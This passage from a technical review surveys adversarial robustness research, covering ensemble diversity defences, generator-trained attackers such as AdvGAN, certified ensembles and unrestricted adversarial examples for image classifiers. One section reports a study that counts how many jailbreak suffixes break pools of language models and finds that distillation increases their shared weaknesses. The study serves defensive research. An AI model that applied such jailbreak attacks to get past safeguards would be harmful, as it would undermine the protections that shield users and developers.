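| TRS, gradient similarity only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, both parts | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

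With only the similarity penalty, the ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD with half the budget, which is the pattern of gradient masking. Adding the smoothness penalty raised accuracy under PGD to 50.5%. Some of this gain is probably unrelated to diversity, since smaller gradients make any single network harder to attack.

None of these ensembles is nearly as robust as a network defended by adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' single adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation budget 1.5 times the one at which TRS kept 15.1%.

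### Smoother members share more attacks

TRS's bound implies that ensemble members should be smooth, but smoothness can also make them more alike. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) studied networks with a low Lipschitz constant, whose outputs change little when the input changes. Each such network is harder to fool on its own, but attacks transfer between them more often, which cancels part of the benefit in an ensemble.

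These findings may be compatible. The TRS bound limits the fraction of all attacks that fool both members. Smoothing can lower that fraction by making every attack less likely to succeed, while increasing the share of successful attacks that also fool the other member.

*LOTOS* (2024) proposes a remedy that works on the layers instead of the final gradients. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which amplifies some directions more than others. LOTOS trains each pair of members so that the directions their corresponding layers amplify most are perpendicular. A perturbation that grows quickly in one member should then grow more slowly in the other.

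### Adding ordinary adversarial training

Developers can combine these methods with adversarial training, using attacks on individual members or on the whole ensemble. When Yang and colleagues added adversarial training to DVERGE, the ensemble had higher clean accuracy and resisted transferred attacks better than one with adversarial training alone, but it was less robust to large white-box perturbations. They attribute the lower robustness to limited capacity, since a network that learns more non-robust features has less room for robust ones.

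*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) proposes iGAT, which computes attacks on the whole ensemble and distributes them among its members. It also adds a penalty for the members' worst weaknesses. iGAT improved existing ensemble defences by up to 17%.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, give more weight to images on which the other members disagree. In an ensemble of three, the first member's vote decides the outcome when the second and third disagree, so those are the images it most needs to get right. Their method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), penalises the difference between a member's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image, and multiplies that penalty by

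$$e^{\mu|h_b-h_c|},$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct label. With μ = 5, the factor is 1 when they agree completely and about 55 when one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. A similar term does the same for clean images.

Li and colleagues trained all the methods below with adversarial examples. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
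|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.6% | 34.7% |
| ADP | 84.2% | 36.1% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| CEAT, favouring clean accuracy | 89.1% | 46.7% |
| CEAT, favouring robustness | 85.7% | 51.8% |

A single PGD-trained network in the *FastAT Benchmark* reached 44.3%, or 50.5% with weight averaging. The comparison is rough because the networks and schedules differ, but it suggests that GAL, ADP and TRS add little or nothing to good adversarial training. CEAT's advantage over a single network is also small, and an ensemble needs several times the computation to classify each image.

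CEAT's penalty also improved the older methods, raising ADP from 36.1% to 43.0% and GAL from 34.7% to 44.2%. It is less clear that focusing on disagreements caused the gain. Li and colleagues support that explanation with a test that applied the penalty to only some of the images, but their description contradicts itself about which ones.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that builds its ensemble inside a single network. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the method makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adding random noise before and after scaling each copy back up. The network processes the copies together, and small classifiers read a prediction from several of its intermediate layers. CrossMax, a function meant to stop any one layer from dominating,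 then combines the predictions. The hope was that an attack would have to fool many resolutions and layers at once.

The evaluation appeared about three months after the original paper and found that attacks adapted to the defence removed most of its claimed robustness. The defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions had masked the gradients, so the first attacks did not optimise well against it, as had happened with ADP. An attacker can get around this by, for instance, averaging the gradient over many noisy runs to recover a useful direction.

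### Certified ensembles

A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, certify an ensemble with randomised smoothing. They add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, run the ensemble on each and return the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least $P_A$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then, for $P_A$ above one half, it cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

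$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and $P_A$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Because $P_A$ is an estimate from samples, the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

CEAR trains five networks with different noise levels, using softened labels from a teacher network, but does not train them on each other's attacks. The different noise levels are meant to make the networks fail differently. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, CEAR certified 20% of images at a radius of 1.0, against 11% for a single smoothed network and 16% for an earlier certified ensemble. At smaller radii, a version with the same noise level for every network often did as well or better.

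These guarantees are much weaker than the accuracies measured under attack. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, and CEAR certifies only 10% of images at a radius of 1.75. Sadig and colleagues also report that AutoAttack's success rate fell from 60% for the earlier ensemble to 46% for CEAR. That drop is less informative because they attacked one member at a time and CEAR deliberately uses noise to obscure its gradients.

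### Weaknesses shared across separately built models

Diversity within an ensemble is hard to maintain if its members learned from the same source. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure this by counting how many different attacks it takes to break a whole pool of models. For a pool of $M$ models and a given input, their systemic adversarial robustness is

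$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\big\{|V| : \text{the attacks in } V \text{ together break at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\big\}.$$

With eight models, the value at δ = 0 is 1/8 if one attack breaks them all and 1 if each model needs its own attack. Finding the true minimum number of attacks is infeasible for large models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy search. They look for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. The result can be higher than the true minimum but never lower.

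They applied this to language models, where an attack is text added to a harmful request to make the model comply. They fine-tuned every model in each pool on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break every model.

| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
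| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Fine-tuning may also have made each model easier to break on its own, which would lower these numbers even if the models shared no new weaknesses. In a separate pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% during training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, but systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%.

An experiment with handwritten digits separates the two effects better. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied MNIST classifiers on labels from one teacher network. Substantially fewer attacks were then needed to break 85% of the classifiers, while the success rate against individual classifiers barely changed. An ensemble with different architectures may therefore not stay diverse if all its members learn from the same teacher.

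## Training a generator network as the attacker

A developer can train a second neural network, the generator, to output a perturbation in a single pass, instead of running FGSM or PGD on every image. The first generators attacked classifiers that were already trained. Researchers then began training the generator and the classifier together, so that the attacks would adapt as the classifier changed.

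### Generators aimed at a fixed classifier

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a generator $g$ to alter images so that a classifier $f$ gives them a chosen wrong label $t$. They froze the classifier and trained the generator to minimise

$$\beta\,L_2\big(g(x),\,x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\; r(f(x),t)\big),$$

where $L_2$ measures distance. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second pulls the classifier's output towards a target $r$, which is the original output with the wrong label moved to the top. Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 the probabilities 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants "7". Baluja and Fischer set the probability of "7" to 1.5 times the highest value and rescale, which gives 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". Keeping the other labels in order means the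 generator can succeed with a smaller change to the image.

With $\beta$ = 0.010, one generator design made the classifier output the target digit 69.1% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 raised the success rate to 95.9%, but the digits looked less like the originals. The attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so these rates are not comparable with those at ε = 0.3.

The attacks transferred poorly. Generators that succeeded 82.5% of the time against their own classifier succeeded only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time against four others. The rate was 15.7% even against a classifier that differed from the original target only in its random starting weights. A generator trained this way would probably need more training whenever the classifier changed.

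### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator, as in an ordinary GAN, to make the attacked images look realistic. Their method, AdvGAN, therefore has three networks: the generator $G$, the discriminator $D$ and the classifier under attack, which stays fixed. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}.$$

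- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,L(\theta, x+G(x), t)$ is the classifier's loss for the wrong label $t$. It is small when the attack works.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x\log(1-D(x+G(x)))$ is the GAN objective, with attacked images in place of generated ones.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$ penalises perturbations longer than $c$. With $c$ = 2, a perturbation of length 1.5 costs nothing and one of length 2.5 costs 0.5.

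On MNIST, the full loss gave an attack success rate of 98.3%, compared with 91.1% without the GAN term. A penalty on the perturbation's length, with no discriminator, gave 86.2%. The discriminator therefore seems to have improved the attack's success rate as well as the images' appearance.

Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 attacks in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an optimiser run separately on each image took over three hours. The trained AdvGAN also no longer needs the classifier's parameters, so Xiao and colleagues call the attack "semi-whitebox".

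"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" reports tests of AdvGAN on networks defended by FGSM training, ensemble adversarial training and PGD training. The attacker did not know about the defence, so the attacks were computed on an undefended network of the same design and then applied to the defended one. AdvGAN succeeded more often than both FGSM and an optimisation-based attack in 14 of 15 pairings of network and defence. For example, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with ensemble adversarial training, it succeeded on 14.3% of images, compared with 10.0% for FGSM and 10.3% for the optimisation-based attack. The exception was a PGD-trained MNIST network, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%. Most attacks failed in every pairing, so these results are more useful for ranking the attacks than for learning how to break the defences.

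AdvGAN also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had released as a public challenge. It reduced the network's accuracy to 88.9%, about as low as their strongest PGD attack did.

Xiao and colleagues suggested using AdvGAN for adversarial training but did not try it.

### Training the generator and the classifier together

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, had already trained a classifier and a generator in alternation. Their generator receives a gradient instead of the image: $\Delta$, the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to the pixels. FGSM applies a fixed rule to such a gradient, taking its sign. Lee and colleagues let the generator learn a better rule by minimising

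$$F(x+G(\Delta))_y + c_g\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2,$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The weight $c_g$ needs careful tuning. If it is too low, the generator makes huge perturbations, and if it is too high, it makes none. The classifier then trains with equal weight on clean and perturbed images.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting classifier was more accurate than one trained with FGSM, both on clean images and under attack. But the attack was a single gradient step, which is a weak test. The generator may also have lagged behind the classifier. Lee and colleagues reasoned that one generator step per classifier step would be enough if the classifier changed slowly, but they set the classifier's learning rate a thousand times higher than the generator's.

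Wang and Yu objected that the two networks in this scheme optimise different objectives, and that feeding in the gradient complicates the updates. Their own generator receives only the image, and both networks share one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; F(\theta,\phi) = \sum_{i}\Big[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, L\big(\theta,\, x_i+\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

The generator's parameters $\phi$ affect only the second term, the loss on perturbed images. Wang and Yu set $\lambda$ = 1, so clean and perturbed images count equally. Each iteration goes as follows:

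1. Take a batch of 64 images and run the generator on them. Its last layer applies the tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. Multiplying by ε then keeps every pixel change within the budget. With ε = 8/256, an output of 0.5 changes a pixel by 4/256.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on the perturbed images, pass the gradient back through the classifier into the generator, and update $\phi$ to raise the loss. Do this five times on the same batch.
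3. Hold the generator fixed and update the classifier to lower $F$ plus a gradient penalty.

The generator takes five steps because the classifier would otherwise overpower it. The classifier can lower its loss by learning to resist the generator's current outputs, whereas the generator has to change a function it uses for every image. Wang and Yu found that when each network took one step at a time, training could settle where the generator seemed unable to improve, although more steps would have made it stronger. Repeating the steps on one batch lets the generator find damaging perturbations for those images before the classifier updates again. On MNIST, they ran five such rounds, or 25 generator steps, for each classifier update.

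The gradient penalty is

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\big\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta,\phi)\big\|^2, \qquad \gamma = 0.01.$$

If the generator takes a small step of size $\sigma$ along its gradient, the loss rises by about $\sigma\|\nabla_\phi F\|^2$. Keeping this gradient small therefore reduces how much the generator's next step can raise the loss, and prevents the two networks from repeatedly undoing each other's progress.

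Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, had earlier derived the same kind of penalty by asking how a classifier should anticipate the generator's response. They trained MNIST classifiers with and without the penalty, then attacked each with a generator trained against it. At their largest budget, 0.4 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the error rate was 36.4% with the penalty and 89.7% without it. The penalty made little difference at small budgets or on CIFAR-10.

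### Comparison with PGD and ensemble training

Wang and Yu tested their classifiers with 10-step PGD, both as a white-box attack and as a transferred one. For the transferred attacks, they trained new copies of the ordinary, PGD-trained and generator-trained networks with different random seeds, then ran FGSM and PGD on each copy. The last column below gives the lowest accuracy across these six attacks. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The wide networks have ten times as many filters per layer.

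| Dataset | Training | Clean | White-box PGD | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD | 98.7% | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| | Generator | 99.3% | 87.1% | 95.2% |
| | Ensemble | 98.7% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.05 | Generator | 96.3% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| | Ensemble | 95.3% | 2.7% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/256 | PGD | 75.3% | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| | Generator | 91.1% | 44.3% | 66.7% |
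| | Ensemble | 87.2% | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | PGD | 83.5% | 60.2% | 68.8% |
| | Generator | 91.3% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | PGD | 66.7% | 38.4% | 49.8% |
| | Generator | 80.2% | 30.3% | 40.3% |

On SVHN, PGD training was again the best defence against white-box PGD, but had lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with an ordinary-sized network, generator training reached 71.0% accuracy on clean images, 18.3% under white-box PGD and 46.6% under the worst transferred attack.

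Generator training clearly preserves clean accuracy better than PGD training, but the evidence for its robustness is weaker. It beat PGD training under white-box attack only on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, where the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy was unusually low, at 75.3%. With wide networks, PGD training was about 8 to 11 points better under attack.

Wang and Yu present their method mainly as a black-box defence, but with wide networks PGD training was also more accurate under the worst transferred attack, by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.5 on CIFAR-100. That attack came from a copy trained with the same method as the target. Such copies were usually the most effective source of attacks, so Wang and Yu suggest keeping the training method secret. Even without attacks from these copies, PGD training's worst-case accuracy with wide networks was still higher than that of Wang and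 Yu's method, at 78.6% against 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% against 58.3% on CIFAR-100.

The comparison with ensemble training is weaker evidence, because Wang and Yu computed all of the ensemble method's training attacks on a single undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues had used several source networks and had also attacked the network being trained. Even so, the two methods performed similarly against transferred attacks on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Wang and Yu concluded that they could not tell whether a fixed set of attackers or an adapting one makes the better black-box defence.

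### What one shared network misses

PGD searches separately for a bad perturbation of each image, while a generator has to produce all its perturbations with the same parameters. It can therefore never do better, on average, than a perfect search on each image:

$$\max_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\varepsilon G_\phi(x), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

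Suppose one image has a loss of 3 when a certain pixel gets brighter and 0.1 when it gets darker, and a second image has the reverse. Searching separately for each image reaches a loss of 3 on both. A generator that cannot tell the images apart must make the same change to both, so its average loss is 1.55. A larger generator can distinguish more cases, but it still has to learn the right change for each one. Training the classifier lowers the loss that the generator reaches (the left side of the inequality), but the loss that separate searches reach (the right side) may stay high.

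Wang and Yu trained several generators against fixed CIFAR-10 classifiers. One generator received only the image's label, so it could produce just ten perturbations, one per class. It still cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 91.6% to 11.2%. Undefended classifiers evidently have weaknesses that are shared across many images, which makes them easy for a generator to attack. PGD training seems to remove most of these weaknesses.

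In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) also trained AdvGAN from scratch against PGD-trained networks. The table compares the strongest generator in each test with PGD, which ran for 10 steps in Wang and Yu's test and 100 in Baytaş and Deb's.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under generator | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yu, CIFAR-10, undefended | 91.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Wang and Yu, CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 75.3% | 70.2% | 41.2% |
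| Wang and Yu, CIFAR-10, generator-trained | 91.1% | 53.7% | 44.3% |
| Baytaş and Deb, CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 85.0% | 45.3% |
| Baytaş and Deb, CIFAR-100, PGD-trained | 59.8% | 55.4% | 22.4% |
| Baytaş and Deb, SVHN, PGD-trained | 90.7% | 88.1% | 40.4% |

Against the PGD-trained networks, the generators did only a small part of the damage that PGD did. A developer who tested one of these networks only with a generator would think it almost immune to attack. The same weakness limits training, because a classifier may learn little more from a generator's examples even when PGD can still fool it on half the images.

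In the third row, a newly trained generator attacked Wang and Yu's classifier, which had trained against a generator of the same design. The classifier's accuracy still fell from 91.1% to 53.7%, so it had learned to resist the particular generator used in its training more than generators of that design in general.

A generator can also find attacks that a gradient step misses. Hamm and Mehra trained an MNIST classifier against FGSM-style attacks until FGSM caused at most 14.4% error at a budget of 0.3. A small generator with three layers of 300 units then caused 100% error at the same budget. The generator probably succeeds because it learns from the loss at the perturbed image, so a misleading gradient at the clean image matters less.

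Hamm and Mehra's generator-trained MNIST classifier had an error rate of only 5.8% to 11.6% under FGSM, which it had never trained on. On CIFAR-10, however, gradient attacks were very effective against the generator-trained classifiers. Hamm and Mehra describe the choice of attackers as a trade-off. Training against the worst attack in a large class is hard, but performance against the worst attack in a small class is a poor guide to performance against attacks outside it.

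### Giving the generator the gradient

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, attributed the generator's weakness to its input. A generator that receives only the image must store all its information about the classifier in its own parameters, and that information goes out of date with every classifier update. If the generator also receives the classifier's current gradient, its output can adjust to each update immediately.

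The experiments compared three attackers, each trained jointly with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The first received only the image. The second, the gradient attacker, also received the gradient of the loss. The two-step attacker started the same way as the gradient attacker, then recomputed the gradient at the perturbed image, as PGD does, and ran the generator again. Because the generator keeps the same parameters for both steps, it acts as a learned optimiser.

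| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only attacker | 94.5% | 0.01% | – | 294 s |
| Gradient attacker | 85.8% | 51.2% | 47.7% | 618 s |
| Two-step attacker | 85.4% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 805 s |
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | – | 1,311 s |

The accuracies for PGD training in this table come from earlier work, so the CIFAR-10 comparison is only approximate. For CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD network themselves. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 22.1% after PGD training, 26.7% after training with the gradient attacker and 29.8% after training with the two-step attacker. The learned attackers were nearly as strong as PGD. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the two-step attacker had 52.7% accuracy against that attacker and 52.1% against 100-step PGD.

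Jiang and colleagues' image-only attacker led to near-zero accuracy, but Wang and Yu reached 44.3% with a generator that also saw only the image. Wang and Yu tested with 10 steps instead of 20, which is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points. More likely, their five generator steps per batch and the gradient penalty kept the generator useful. Giving the generator the gradient helps, but an image-only generator doesn't have to fail as completely as Jiang and colleagues' did.

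They reported much higher figures when they added their gradient attacker to adversarial interpolation training, which changes the labels as well as the images. Clean accuracy was 91.7%, and accuracy under 100-step PGD was 79.2%. The best methods in the *FastAT Benchmark* reach only about 50% under AutoAttack, so the 79.2% figure is suspect until someone runs a comparable test.

*LAS-AT* (2022) instead keeps PGD as the attack and trains a strategy network to set its step size, number of steps and maximum perturbation for each image. The settings for the same image change as the classifier becomes more robust. PGD still searches separately for each image, which avoids the limit of a shared generator but requires repeated passes through the classifier.

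*Rob-GAN* (2019) also uses a GAN with a separate attacker. The generator makes fake images, the attacker perturbs real ones, and the discriminator trains on both. The paper reports that training them together made the classifier more robust than an earlier form of adversarial training did, and also improved the generator's images.

### Rewarding varied attacks

A generator may keep producing similar perturbations, which the classifier can learn to resist without becoming generally robust. Jang and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this by giving the generator random noise along with the image and its gradient, and by rewarding variety in the training loss. They also applied the generator repeatedly to strengthen each attack. According to Baytaş and Deb, the resulting CIFAR-10 classifier had 78.9% accuracy on clean images, 39.7% under 10-step PGD and 38.4% under 100-step PGD. Its accuracy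 under attack was well below that of classifiers trained against the gradient-fed attackers of Jiang and colleagues, but the small drop between 10 and 100 steps suggests that the measured robustness was real.

Baytaş and Deb gave their generator only noise as input. It turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, which they clip to the budget. They avoided tanh because it pushed most values to −1 or 1, which reduced variety.

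They also replaced the usual loss. Their generator maximises the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal representations of a batch of clean images and those of their perturbed versions. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. For two clean points at 0 and 10 and two perturbed points at 9 and 1, total movement is least when 0 is paired with 1 and 10 with 9, even if each perturbed point came from the other image. The calculation doesn't use labels. They train the classifier to classify the perturbed images correctly and to keep the same distance small.

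These are its CIFAR-10 results next to those for standard PGD training. CW is an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner.

| Attack | Noise-fed generator | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 80.0% | 62.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.0% | 49.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.5% | 45.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| CW, 20 steps | 41.2% | 47.0% |
| CW, 100 steps | 27.5% | 46.5% |
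| AdvGAN | 72.4% | 85.0% |

The noise-fed method looks far better than PGD training under short attacks but far worse under the longest one. Its accuracy under PGD falls by 20 points between 7 and 100 steps, while the PGD-trained network loses 4. A drop this large suggests that the gradient is a poor guide and that short searches stop too early. The PGD-trained network also withstands AdvGAN better, even though the noise-fed method trains its classifier on generated attacks. Under 100-step CW, the noise-fed method stayed ahead of PGD training on CIFAR-100 (38.3% to 22.9%) and SVHN (46.3% to 41.6%), but its accuracy was still falling as the attacks got longer.

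Wang and Yu's experiments also give some reason to doubt that noise is enough input for a generator. Their noise-fed generator reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 45.3%, while an image-fed one reduced it to 6.1%. But when they trained classifiers jointly with generators fed images, noise or labels, accuracy under PGD was similar, between 33% and 38%. They concluded that the number and size of the training steps matter more than the generator's design.

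Generators that turn random noise into perturbations are also used outside image classification. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) adapts AdvGAN to attack a communication system that relies on neural networks. Its generator $G$ takes a short random vector $m$, and the attack adds the output to the signal $r$, giving $r + G(m)$. A discriminator learns to tell the perturbed signal from a real one, which trains the generator to make perturbations that are hard to detect.

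### Speed and black-box attackers

A trained generator produces adversarial examples very quickly, but adversarial training has to keep updating it. In Wang and Yu's method, each batch takes five generator steps, each of which needs a pass through the classifier. The classifier's own update needs at least two more passes because of the gradient penalty, for a total of at least seven. That is close to the eight passes of 7-step PGD training, and it doesn't include the computation inside the generator.

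Jiang and colleagues saved more time. Training with their gradient attacker was 2.1 times as fast as 10-step PGD training, and training with their two-step attacker was 1.6 times as fast. Good one-step methods such as LIET are faster still and produce models about as robust as those from PGD training. A developer who mainly wants to shorten training therefore has little reason to add a second network.

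The case for using generators in black-box defence is that the attacker is limited. Wang and Yu point out that PGD training prepares a classifier for an attacker who can tailor each perturbation to the classifier's exact parameters, and that this reduces its accuracy on clean inputs. A generator is a weaker and perhaps more realistic attacker, since its output does not depend directly on those parameters.

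But frozen source models seem to work better for this purpose. On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 88.6% accuracy under its worst transferred attack, compared with 62.7% for Wang and Yu's wide network, or 76.0% if attacks from a copy of that network are left out. PubDef was also about five points more accurate on clean images. The tests used different networks and attacks, but the gap is large. PubDef also doesn't have to keep two networks in balance during training. Wang and Yu suggested combining attacks from frozen models with those from an adapting generator.

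## Generating whole new inputs as counter-examples

The generators in the previous section add a small perturbation to an existing image, so the original label still applies. A generative model can instead produce an entirely new image, such as a handwritten 7. If a classifier labels it as a 1, the developer can add it to the training data as a 7. Such an image is called an unrestricted adversarial example, because no perturbation budget limits how much it can differ from an existing image. The main problem is finding the correct label, since there is no original image to take it from.

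### Searching a GAN for mistakes

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a GAN whose generator $G$ takes a class label along with the usual random numbers $z$, called the latent code. $G(z, 7)$ should therefore look like a 7 for any $z$. They then kept the intended class $y$ fixed and searched for a code whose image the classifier $f$ would give a wrong label $t$, by minimising

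$$-\log f\big(t \mid G(z,y)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-r,\,0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c\big(y \mid G(z,y)\big).$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives the wrong label. The second keeps each of the $m$ numbers in the code within about $r$ of a random starting code $z^0$. Without it, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The third uses $c$, a second classifier trained with the GAN, to keep the image in its intended class. This works best if $c$ and $f$ make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not prove.

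Paid crowd workers checked the labels. Five people saw each image and chose a class or "N/A", and the majority vote counted as the true label. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of these votes matched the known labels.

The table compares the latent search with ordinary perturbation attacks on networks adversarially trained with PGD or similar methods. The latent search succeeded only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label and the workers confirmed the intended class.

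| Dataset | Perturbation attack | Latent search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA (male or female face) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The table shows that robustness to small changes to real images gives little protection against new images. It does not show which attack is better, because the perturbation attacks had a budget and the latent search did not.

These mistakes were fairly specific to the network under attack. A ResNet with ordinary training correctly classified 92.7% of the confirmed images that fooled the PGD-trained MNIST network. A developer would therefore probably have to search for images that fool the current model, because it would misclassify few images in a stored collection made with another model.

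### How often the label is wrong

Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST networks certified against small perturbations. For each network, they generated 10,000 images that it misclassified, and the workers confirmed the intended class for 86.6% and 88.8% of them. The workers confirmed over 96% of the images meant to be an 8 for both networks, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of those meant to be a 1. A developer who skipped this check would give an incorrect or meaningless label to about one image in eight, and to about half of the 1s.

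Searching for a classifier's mistakes increases the share of images with wrong labels. Suppose 2% of a generator's images do not belong to their intended class, and the classifier recognises what they really show but gets 3% of the correctly labelled images wrong. If the developer keeps every image on which the classifier disagrees with the intended label, about 40% of the collection has the wrong label. If retraining then cuts the classifier's real error rate to 0.5%, that share rises to about 80% in the next collection. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) measures the right quantity for this purpose, which is how many images keep their intended label among those that people can recognise and the classifier assigns to a different class.

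Wrong labels also have a large influence on training. If a classifier correctly assigns a clear 7 a probability of 0.95 of being a 7 and 0.03 of being a 1, its loss is 0.05 when the label is 7 but 3.5 when the label is 1, so training on the wrong label pushes the classifier strongly toward classifying this 7 as a 1.

Automatic filters catch only some of these errors. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared five generators on three tasks, using 220 human assessors and two automatic validators. The validators use a model trained to reconstruct ordinary images, and reject any image it reconstructs badly. They accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched the assessors' 78% of the time. But they check only whether an image is recognisable as belonging to the task, so a clear 7 labelled as a 1 would pass. Riccio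 and Tonella found that generated images did not always keep their expected label.

An image can also keep its label but look artificial. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 people to judge images from six unrestricted attacks that modify real photographs. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models, a common type of image generator. People noticed the changes made by all six. OpenAI's GPT-4o also consistently flagged the images from four of the attacks, so developers could use a similar model for a first check. An odd-looking image with the right label can still be useful for training, but the classifier may learn to recognise the generator's traces, much as networks learned to recognise traces of FGSM during one-step training.

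### Training on pairs of images

One way to avoid needing a label is to generate two nearly identical images and train the classifier to give both the same answer. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, search for two latent codes that produce similar images but very different classifier outputs:

$$\max_{z,z'}\; L\big(C(G(z)),\,C(G(z'))\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le d.$$

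Here $C$ is the classifier and $L$ measures how much its two outputs differ. The limit $d$ applies to the images, not the codes, and depends on the attack budget and how closely the generator can reproduce real images. Training then lowers this worst-case difference along with the ordinary loss on labelled images. Without the ordinary loss, the classifier could reduce the difference to zero by giving every image the same answer.

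For MNIST, Jalal and colleagues started with a network that had gone through PGD training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They then repeated these steps about ten times:

1. Find 50 pairs of generated images that the network classifies differently.
2. Take one small gradient step to bring the outputs for each pair closer together.
3. Continue PGD training on real images for five epochs.

The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD on real test images. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

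| Training | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 75.9% |
| TRADES | 91.8% | 68.9% |
| PGD with generated pairs | 96.3% | 95.2% |

The network in the last row did surprisingly well, losing only about one point when the budget rose well beyond the one used in training, while the others lost 14 and 23. Gradient masking could produce the same pattern, and PGD would not reveal it, just as it did not for Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network.

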